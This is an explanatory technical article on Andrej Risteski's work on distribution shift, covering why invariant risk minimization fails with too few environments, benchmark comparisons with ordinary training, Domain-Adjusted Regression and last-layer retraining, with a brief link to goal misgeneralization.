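# Andrej Risteski's theory of distribution shift and its bearing on AI robustness and safety

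## What problem does Risteski's work on distribution shift address?

Andrej Risteski is a machine learning theorist at Carnegie Mellon University. Between 2020 and 2022, he and several co-authors, most often Elan Rosenfeld and Pradeep Ravikumar, wrote several papers on distribution shift, the difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Models often perform worse when the data change, and testing on held-out training data doesn't reveal this in advance. One response is to change the training objective so that the model ignores correlations that won't hold in new data. The best-known of the papers proves that one such method, invariant risk minimization, often fails.

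### Cows, camels and environments

The standard example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low error by associating green with cows and beige with camels, so it misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

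In a narrow sense, the training worked. Ordinary training, which theorists call empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the training data, and in those data the background did predict the animal. But the network lacks out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, meaning good performance on data from a distribution it wasn't trained on.

Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping track of where the data came from, so that a learner can discover that grass is the wrong clue without seeing the beach. An environment, or domain, is a subset of the data that comes from one distribution, such as photographs from one country or X-rays from one hospital. In their example, cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one environment and in 90% of those from another. The link between grass and cows is strong in both, but its strength varies, while a cow's shape stays the same.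 Practitioners usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys the information about what changed between environments.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) name the two kinds of clue. An invariant feature, such as the animal's shape, has the same relation to the label in every environment. An environmental feature, such as the grass, has a relation to the label that changes between environments. Much of the literature calls environmental features "spurious", but Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because other authors had used it for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. That broader use includes features that the label itself causes, whose correlation with the label is real.

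Their target is the optimal invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses all the invariant features and nothing else. It is usually less accurate on the training data than a classifier that also uses the grass, but it has the lowest worst-case error over all the environments that might turn up.

A toy regression in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues shows how badly a predictor can fail in a new environment. A variable $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a third variable $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Since $X_2$ is almost a clean copy of $Y$, a regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If something sets $X_2$ to a million in a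 new environment, the ERM predictor outputs a number above 900,000 whatever $Y$ is, while the rule "predict $X_1$" works as well as before. The training data contained a hint of this problem, because a regression on $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in both environments, while every regression that involves $X_2$ has coefficients that differ between them.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to pick up that hint automatically, including in images, where nobody hands the learner a list of variables. They split the model into a featurizer $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $\beta$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $\mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta)$ for the average loss in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of training environments. In the notation of Rosenfeld and colleagues,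 the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}\mathcal{R}^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}.$$

The objective is to find the featurizer with the lowest average loss among those for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Without the constraint, this is ERM. The constraint alone is not enough, because a featurizer that discards all the information satisfies it trivially but is useless for prediction.

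The cow example shows why people expected the constraint to remove environmental features. Suppose that each country supplies equally many cows and camels, and that camels stand on sand exactly as often as cows stand on grass. Take a featurizer that outputs only the color of the background. A picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. Under the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), the best classifier outputs the correct probability, so no single $\beta$ is optimal in both countries and the constraint excludes this featurizer. A featurizer that outputs the animal's shape satisfies the constraint. If the loss only counted mistakes, "green means cow" would be the best background rule in both countries, and the constraint would not exclude the background featurizer.

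The problem is hard to solve as stated because each constraint contains its own optimization, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. For each environment, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier, which is zero when no small change to the classifier would help, and add its squared length to the training loss. A number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

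The argument so far uses one feature and two environments, but a featurizer can mix many environmental features. With few environments, the relation between some mixture and the label may happen to look constant. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in their linear model, IRM keeps using environmental features unless there are more environments than environmental features.

### Does any method beat ordinary training?

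Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four authors, also ran the best-known test of such methods. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, points out that papers in the field used different datasets, networks and tuning, so nobody could compare their results. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, with nine algorithms (including ERM and IRM) and seven image datasets. For each dataset, they hid one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's tuning parameters and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

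ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, had the highest average, 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for choosing among the trained models, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of them. They attributed ERM's strength to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledged that rival methods might also benefit from these.

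Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in which the relation between color and label changes from domain to domain, the situation IRM was meant for. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using data pooled from the training domains, all nine algorithms scored about 52%, barely better than chance. When they chose using data from the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Good settings for IRM therefore existed, but there was no way to find them without data from the hidden domain.

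The finding has mostly held up on standard image data, in a slightly weaker form. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on four DomainBed datasets for methods that all use a ResNet-50 network. ERM scores 59.8%, IRM 52.2%, and the best specialized method, SAGM, 61.9%. SAGM's two-point gain over ERM is real, but ERM also scores 61.9% in the same table when it uses a small vision transformer. The gap between ERM and IRM is much wider than in the original study, where they average 60.4% and 58.7% on the same four datasets, so IRM's tuning probably differed.

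Two papers of October 2026 report different results for specialized methods. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), ERM outperformed the specialized method on all four datasets by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but four datasets were too few to establish the difference statistically. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets for a new causal method, in experiments that froze the network's features. In a check that trained the whole network and tested it on one held-out domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. That domain consists of ordinary photographs, on which the pretrained network already had little room to improve, so the check is weak evidence about harder domains.

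Results are more mixed outside image classification. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on motion-sensor data with thirteen training objectives. The alternatives to ERM rarely beat it consistently. Changing the network's architecture helped more, and combining components often helped even more. Model selection remained a bottleneck, as it had been in DomainBed. When Napoli and Borin selected models using only training-domain data, they captured 53% of the available gain when the dataset changed and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

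Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and vibration signals. They call the gains over ERM marginal, which slightly understates their results. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, and on one video dataset the best method led by about five points. But no method won reliably. MBCD, which led on that video and audio data, scored below ERM on the motor faults.

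Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, argue that ordinary training is hard to beat because of the benchmarks used. In the standard image datasets, a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a painting, so a single classifier can do well in every domain, and pooling the data is a sensible way to find it. In other tasks the right answer depends on the domain, for example when annotators disagree about which sentences are offensive. Zhu and colleagues prove that pooled ERM is then suboptimal, and that a classifier with information about the domain can do strictly better. The possible gain is at most the share of cases on which the best informed classifier and the best pooled classifier disagree. Their remedy gives the model information about the domain, whereas IRM tries to make the domain irrelevant.

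Pretraining is another part of the explanation. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) sorted DomainBed images by how well CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text, had already aligned them with their labels. Leading methods did nearly as well as possible on the well-aligned images but much worse on the rest. This suggests that much of the apparent generalization was already present before specialized training.

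ERM's record on these benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence about cases like the cow on the beach than it may seem. In most DomainBed datasets, the domain changes how the pictures look but carries little information about the label. The benchmarks seldom test a clue that predicts the label well in training but whose link to the label then disappears or reverses, which is the case where theory can contribute most.

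### The link to goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training signal was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count spurious correlations in image classification as instances of this failure. For example, a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behaves as if its goal were to detect snow.

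The cow classifier fits the same description, which makes the theory of distribution shift relevant to AI safety. Shah and colleagues require only that a system's behavior be consistent with a goal, not that the system represent one internally. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski published their theorems two years earlier, and because those theorems are about classifiers, applying them to the goals of AI systems is an inference.

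### Risteski's papers and his public record

Risteski earned his doctorate at Princeton under Sanjeev Arora and then held a research fellowship at MIT, according to his biography at Yale FDS. The biography describes his main aim as a mathematical understanding of the statistical and algorithmic problems in modern machine learning. Two of his grants, an Amazon Research Award and a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, have out-of-distribution learning in their titles. By November 2025 he was an associate professor, according to Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series*.

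ML Anthology's page *Risteski, Andrej* lists four papers that deal directly with distribution shift, all from machine learning conferences or their workshops:

- *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (ICLR 2021), with Elan Rosenfeld and Pradeep Ravikumar.
- *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (AISTATS 2022), with Rosenfeld and Ravikumar. It proves that ERM remains optimal in a linear setting, and that extrapolating beyond the training environments is exponentially harder than interpolating between them.
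- *Iterative Feature Matching* (NeurIPS 2022), with Yining Chen, Rosenfeld, Mark Sellke and Tengyu Ma. It seeks provable guarantees from a number of environments that grows only logarithmically.
- *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (a NeurIPS 2022 workshop), with Rosenfeld and Ravikumar. It introduces the method DARE, along with evidence that ordinary training may already produce the features a network needs on new data.

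Rosenfeld is the first author of three of these, and Chen is the first author of *Iterative Feature Matching*. Since then Risteski has published mostly on generative models, language models and scientific computing, especially neural networks that solve differential equations, but he has not dropped distribution shift altogether. According to the Bay Area Science abstract for his March 2025 talk at Berkeley, *Theoretical perspectives on modern machine learning paradigms*, people often deploy models in situations very unlike their training, and the talk would offer "mathematical sandboxes" for diagnosing the failures of invariance-based methods.

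A search of Risteski's biographies, talk abstracts, grants and publication lists found no public statement from him on existential risk, alignment or AI governance. Some of his technical papers touch on subjects that safety researchers also study. A NeurIPS 2023 paper with Kaiyue Wen, Yuchen Li and Bingbin Liu deals with the limits of certain ways of interpreting transformers, the networks behind current language models. The CSAuthors bibliography *Andrej Risteski* also lists a 2025 paper on adversarial attacks against language models. Neither title indicates a position on AI risk.

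## When does training for invariance fail?

Using a simple model of how the data arise, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail when there are too few training environments. It can also fail when a flexible network computes the features, because the network can behave invariantly on almost all of the training data and still rely on environmental features once the data change.

### The data model

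The label $y$ is $1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. It sets the average values of $d_c$ invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, which vary around those averages with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The learner receives only the observation $x$. In the cow example, $x$ is the photograph, $z_c$ is the animal's shape and $z_e$ is the background. The function $f$ is injective, so two different sets of features never produce the same observation, and a good enough featurizer could recover the features from $x$.

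The learner knows which of the $E$ training environments each sample came from and has unlimited data from each, so more data from the same environments wouldn't prevent the failures. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $E$ to be smaller than $d_c$, and $d_c$ to be much smaller than $d_e$.

### The linear theorem

If $f$ and the featurizer are both linear, then by the theorem IRM's best solution is the optimal invariant predictor when $E > d_e$ and some other predictor when $E \le d_e$.

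With too few training environments, IRM can use a feature $p\cdot z_e$, where $p$ is a unit vector in the space of environmental features. The feature's best coefficient in environment $e$ is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, and the feature satisfies IRM's constraint if this coefficient is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one linear equation that $p$ must satisfy. When $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some $p$ satisfies all of them. This feature carries information about the label, so adding it to the invariant features lowers the training loss, and the combination does better on IRM's objective than the optimal invariant predictor.

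The paper gives no numerical example, but its construction is easy to carry out by hand. Let the two classes be equally common, and let there be one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1. There are two environmental features and two training environments, so $E = d_e$. The direction $p = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ passes IRM's test:

| Environment | $\mu_e$ | $\sigma_e^2$ | Best coefficient on $p\cdot z_e$ | Accuracy, invariant feature alone | Accuracy, invariant feature plus $p\cdot z_e$ |
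|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ | 69% | 81% |
| Training 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | $\sqrt{2}$ | 69% | 87% |
| New | (−1, −2) | 1 | $-3\sqrt{2}$ | 69% | 7% |

The learner cannot detect the problem from the two training environments, because the combined predictor performs better and has optimal coefficients in both. In the new environment, the correlation between the environmental features and the label is reversed, and the combined predictor is wrong 93% of the time.

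Adding the third environment to training would have ruled out $p$, because its best coefficient there is $-3\sqrt{2}$ instead of $\sqrt{2}$. No other environmental direction would have worked either. If $c$ is the common value of $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ for such a direction $p$, the first two environments require $p = (c, c)$. The third then requires $-3c = c$, so $c = 0$ and $p = 0$. Mixtures of the invariant feature with environmental ones also fail, so the invariant feature is the only useful solution.

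IRM can even accept a predictor that ignores the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the environmental features are informative enough in the training environments, such a predictor can have lower error there than the optimal invariant predictor. In the example, a predictor that uses only $p\cdot z_e$ is right 76% and 84% of the time in training, but 2% of the time in the new environment.

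The threshold $E > d_e$ needs a small correction, because the proof works only from $d_e+2$ environments onward. It assumes that the environments are not degenerate, which Rosenfeld and colleagues say almost always holds. But one of their conditions compares different linear relations among the environmental means, and with exactly $d_e+1$ environments there is only one such relation, so the condition can't hold. A counterexample needs only one environmental feature and two environments, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 2 and variance 3. With the same invariant feature as before, the mixture $z_c + 0.618\,z_e$ has the same best coefficient, 1.618, in both environments. It is right 83% and 88% of the time, so IRM selects it over the invariant feature even though $E > d_e$. The number of environments still has to grow in step with the number of environmental features.

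A small experiment on artificial data supports this. Rosenfeld and colleagues used three invariant and six environmental features and ran IRM five times, varying the number of environments. They then reversed the correlations between the environmental features and the label. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM on the reversed data. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, as it did in some runs with exactly six. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

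### The non-linear theorem

In the linear case, enough environments solve the problem because each one constrains the learner further. This reasoning doesn't apply to a non-linear featurizer, which can treat different regions of the data differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalized objective and still fails. The simplified version of their theorem sets every environmental variance to 1.

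In high-dimensional Gaussian data, almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean. The construction therefore uses balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, centered on each training mean $\mu_e$ and on its mirror image $-\mu_e$, the mean for the opposite label. These balls contain nearly all of the training data. The featurizer outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier on top uses the ERM coefficients.

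The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 2$ and 100 environmental features, that is about four samples in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so it is exponentially small in $d_e$. The constructed predictor is almost indistinguishable from the optimal invariant predictor on the training data.

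Now take a new environment whose mean lies at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every training mean and every mirror image, for some margin $\delta > 0$. Almost all of its samples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is simply ERM. The exceptions are at most a fraction

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the samples. With ten training environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005. If the new mean is also a strong enough reversal of a combination of the training means, the predictor's error exceeds $0.975 - q$, far worse than guessing. This last step assumes that the ERM coefficients work reasonably well in every training environment.

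Only some reversals make the predictor fail. It doesn't fail in an environment that exactly reverses a single training environment, because that environment's samples fall in the mirror-image balls, where the predictor is invariant.

The theorem proves that a bad, nearly optimal solution exists, but not that gradient descent, the procedure that trains real networks, would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the bad solution will often score better on the penalized objective when $d_e$ is large, because it gains a little accuracy outside the balls and adds almost no penalty. They add that a learner with finite data would need exponentially many samples even to distinguish the two predictors. That is a good reason not to treat a low IRM penalty as evidence of invariance. But a network would have to learn a very specific switch between regions, and the proof gives no reason to think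 that ordinary training produces one.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize the training environments. The objection is fair, but the example only requires little overlap between the training data and the new environment, and the training environments can overlap heavily with each other. IRM was designed for new environments that overlap little with the training data. As Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, ERM could be expected to do just as well if the training environments covered all the possibilities.

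### Is ERM the best possible method?

Two companion papers seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether any method can beat ERM. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) treats domain generalization as a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses a test distribution, and the learner incurs the predictor's average loss on that distribution. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of this best predictor.

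The adversary can only reweight a fixed set of known environments. In interpolation, it chooses an ordinary mixture, such as 30% of one hospital's data and 70% of another's. Even against this weak adversary, every learner's regret grows at least as fast as $\log T$. ERM, which plays the predictor with the lowest total loss so far, achieves that rate. It is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst case by more than a constant factor.

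In extrapolation, the weights still sum to 1 but some may be slightly negative, so the adversary can exaggerate the differences between environments. If the adversary reacts to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks. If it must fix its whole sequence in advance, the guarantee is possible but NP-hard to achieve, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm and most computer scientists believe none exists. With unlimited computing time, the best possible regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and a version of ERM that adds random noise to the objective reaches it, so extrapolation doesn't require vastly more experience even though it is much harder computationally.

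*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in a variant of the Gaussian model. Each environment has its own covariance matrix, which describes how the environmental features vary together and includes a random part, so these features no longer vary equally in all directions. The test environments are copies of the training environments with the environmental means reversed.

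The number of environments that ERM and IRM need still grows linearly with the number of environmental features. With fewer environments, in some cases every linear classifier that does moderately well in all the training environments is wrong at least half the time in every test environment. A feature built only from environmental directions can again pass IRM's invariance test.

Iterative feature matching needs only logarithmically many environments. It divides them into small groups and handles one group at a time:

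1. Using the first group, it finds the largest set of feature directions whose covariances, given the label, are the same in every environment of the group. It discards the rest.
2. It repeats this on the remaining directions with a fresh group, until only as many directions are left as there are invariant features.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

A combination of environmental features may match by chance within one group, but it is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round therefore removes a constant fraction of the environmental directions and, with high probability, none of the invariant ones. Going from 1,000 environmental features to a million would only double the number of rounds.

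The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. The online game makes no assumption about which features are invariant, and its adversary only reweights known environments, which cannot produce an environment with reversed means. Chen and colleagues also measure worst-case error instead of regret, and their algorithm is given the number of invariant features and relies on the distribution of those features given the label never changing. ERM is hard to beat without such knowledge, but a suitable algorithm can do far better when the knowledge is available and correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a linear model with fairly special assumptions. In their experiment with 32 environmental features and 3 to 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy. On a modified set of handwritten digits, its matching stage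 would not have extracted useful features, so they tested related methods instead.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of environments needed even further, in the original Gaussian model. Its two algorithms first find the environmental directions, then train on what is left. The first algorithm compares the average observation for a given label across environments. The invariant part of that average is constant, so any difference must lie in an environmental direction, and $d_e+1$ environments are enough to find all of them. The second compares covariances. If two environments have different environmental variances, the difference between their covariance matrices reveals every environmental direction, so two environments are enough.

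In the worked example above, the variances were 1 and 2, so this second method would have found the invariant feature from the same two environments where IRM failed. The information was in the data, but the IRM objective doesn't use it. The IRM theorem therefore limits one family of objectives, not learning from few environments in general.

### Is the problem IRM or its practical version?

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments doesn't fix. The principle behind IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation, but the practical method allows only a linear one, which they show makes the test weaker. The full version requires each value of the representation to predict the same average label in every environment, while the linear version requires only that scaling all the predictions up or down wouldn't reduce the loss in any environment.

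Their example has two binary clues, modeled on the digit and the color in Colored MNIST. The digit clue disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. The color clue disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, but 90% of the time in the test environment. Full IRM ignores the color and has a squared loss of 0.18 everywhere. In the test environment, ERM's loss rises to 0.28 and linear IRM's to 0.38, even though IRM was meant to improve on ERM. Linear IRM can fail like this even with infinitely many training environments. But when the digit clue disagrees 25% of the time and the color clue disagrees 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments, linear IRM finds the same predictor as full IRM.

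The most general defense of the full version comes from Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They prove that its solution has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments, without assuming linear or Gaussian data. Their conditions are that:

- every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all possible environments;
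- the training data cover the full range of the invariant inputs;
- the representation has enough dimensions;
- some technical requirements hold, such as continuity in the case of regression.

The first condition matters most because it excludes the situation in the worked example, where a feature was invariant only in training. Toyota and Fukumizu say that this condition doesn't hold in general, and that nobody has yet worked out which training environments would guarantee it in their setting. They also assume that the learner solves the optimization problem exactly. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the failure results. IRM works when the training environments expose every false invariance, and the linear theorem shows how many environments that can take.

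In a more recent test, IRM succeeded under favorable conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) applied it to text classification with a frozen language model and only two training environments. The researchers gave each dataset a misleading clue, for example by inserting words that usually matched the label. They made the clue stronger in one environment than in the other, then reversed it at test time. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of clue, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected when a method gives up a useful clue.

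It also did well with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy after the reversal rose from 43% to 79%. The results were weaker when the clue was an actor's name inserted into film reviews. A moderate penalty raised accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

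Two environments were probably enough because the experiments varied one designated clue and kept the rest of the task stable, so in the terms of the linear theorem, there were very few environmental features to remove. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on whether the clue is visibly unstable across the environments. Someone who already knows which clue to worry about can choose such environments, but this is much harder when the clue is unknown or there are hundreds of them.

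### How later papers cite the theorems

Robustness researchers sometimes cite Rosenfeld and colleagues for slightly more or less than they proved. Wang and colleagues report the linear threshold accurately, but they write that IRM fails to learn invariant predictors in the non-linear case, where the theorem shows only that a bad solution exists. Toyota and Fukumizu mention only the positive half of the linear theorem, that IRM's predictor relies on invariant features, and omit the number of environments this requires. Grunenwald and colleagues stay closer to the non-linear theorem, citing the work to say that a model with spare capacity may satisfy the invariance penalty without generalizing as intended.

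## Do ordinarily trained networks already have the features they need?

IRM and many competing methods train the whole network with a new objective, on the assumption that ordinary training produces the wrong features. But a network's errors on new data could come from its features or from the final linear layer that turns them into a prediction. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) designed an experiment to find out which. Their results support feature sufficiency, the claim that a trained network's features already allow a simple classifier to do well on the new distribution.

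### The frozen-feature experiment

The experiment used several image datasets from DomainBed and hid one domain at a time. It had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, with ERM on the training domains only.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that the features can no longer change.
3. Fit a new linear classifier on the frozen features, using labeled images from all the domains, including the hidden one.

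Rosenfeld and colleagues call the last step "cheating", because the standard test gives a method no data from the hidden domain. They still measured accuracy on images the classifier hadn't trained on. For comparison, they trained a whole network with the same access to the hidden domain, which shows how well a network could do without distribution shift.

With a new linear classifier on top of ERM's features, accuracy in the hidden domain was 10 to 15 points higher than the state of the art at the time. The new classifier would have made little difference if those features had been useless there. It usually did about as well as the whole network trained with the same access, and sometimes better, but on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

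Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether their result arose only because a ResNet-50 has so many features that a linear classifier can fit almost anything with them. They repeated the procedure on the pretrained network without fine-tuning it. The linear classifier did not do well, so the useful features must have come from ERM training on the other domains. Their result also held for networks with fewer features, although the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank when very few were left.

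The experiment shows that a good linear classifier exists for these features, but not how to find it without labeled data from the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture more broadly that ERM's features are good enough for many applications. They point out that sufficient features need not be meaningful, and that getting meaningful features may depend on training the whole system together. The choice of datasets also limits the result, since DomainBed seldom tests a misleading clue.

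### Domain-Adjusted Regression

With some labeled data from the new domain, last-layer retraining, which freezes the features and refits the final linear classifier, may be enough. Without such data, the classifier has to be learned from the training domains alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) for this case, which treats each domain as a distorted version of one shared representation and tries to undo the distortion.

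DARE first whitens the features of each domain $e$, multiplying them by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_e$ is their covariance matrix. Afterwards, the features in every domain have variance 1 and don't correlate with each other. It would also make sense to subtract each domain's mean $\mu_e$, but nobody knows the mean of the test domain in advance. DARE instead requires that the mean have no effect on the prediction: given a training domain's mean features, the classifier must assign the same probability to all $k$ classes. It then fits one linear predictor $\beta$ for all the domains:

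$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\ y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e)=\tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the frozen features, $\ell$ is the logistic loss, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the test domain, DARE uses the average of the training domains' whitening matrices. This guess was fairly accurate for most domains and least accurate for the sketches in the PACS dataset.

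IRM discards features whose relation to the label varies, while DARE is meant to align them so that they remain usable. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the alignment by fitting a separate classifier to each domain and measuring the cosine similarity between classifiers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On the VLCS dataset, whitening raised the average similarity from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72.

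The paper also gives a minimax guarantee in a linear model of the frozen features. When an adversary sees the predictor and then chooses a new domain, no other linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error. The adversary can exploit any direction in which the training domains' means already differ, up to an overall limit on the size of the new mean, but new kinds of variation must stay within a bound. Rosenfeld and colleagues think this restriction is unavoidable, because the training data can't show how to handle a kind of variation that never occurs in them.

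The guarantee doesn't show that DARE is better than a predictor that always outputs zero. In the simplest case, errors in the guessed whitening don't mix the directions in which the training means vary with the other directions. Both predictors then have a worst-case squared error of $(1+\rho^2)\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$, where $\beta^*$ is the true weight vector and $\rho$ is the largest mean that the adversary may choose. If the errors do mix the directions, the paper's formula generally adds a positive term for DARE but not for the zero predictor, so the claim of optimality holds only in the simple case. DARE's advantage depends on a good guess of the whitening matrix, and the case for DARE is mainly empirical.

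Rosenfeld and colleagues compared several ways of fitting the last layer to the same frozen features, this time without access to the hidden domain. Averaged over the domains of each dataset, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

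DARE beat ERM on 15 of the 18 domains. On domain A of Office-Home, which contains artistic images, it scored 64.7% and ERM 61.4%. Its worst result was on domain L of VLCS, where it scored 62.5% and ERM 66.1%. DARE's average gains were at most about 3 points, while access to the test domain made gains of 10 to 15 points possible, so the features may be sufficient, but DARE leaves much of the information in them unused.

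IRM also did better than ERM on three of the four datasets, although it had often done worse when used to train the whole network. But its accuracy fell as the invariance penalty grew, so Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that its advantage came mainly from weighting every domain equally, which ERM can also do.

### Last-layer retraining against misleading clues

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a similar conclusion on data with a misleading clue. They cite the DARE paper as "independent and concurrent work", but write that it deals with new domains instead of spurious correlations and uses last-layer retraining only as motivation, not as its proposed method.

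Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds have the background that matches their type. A network that relies on the background does badly on the rest, such as waterbirds on land, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the combination of label and clue it handles worst. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, then refitted the last layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. They compared the result with group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data.

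| Task | Misleading clue | ERM | ERM, last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

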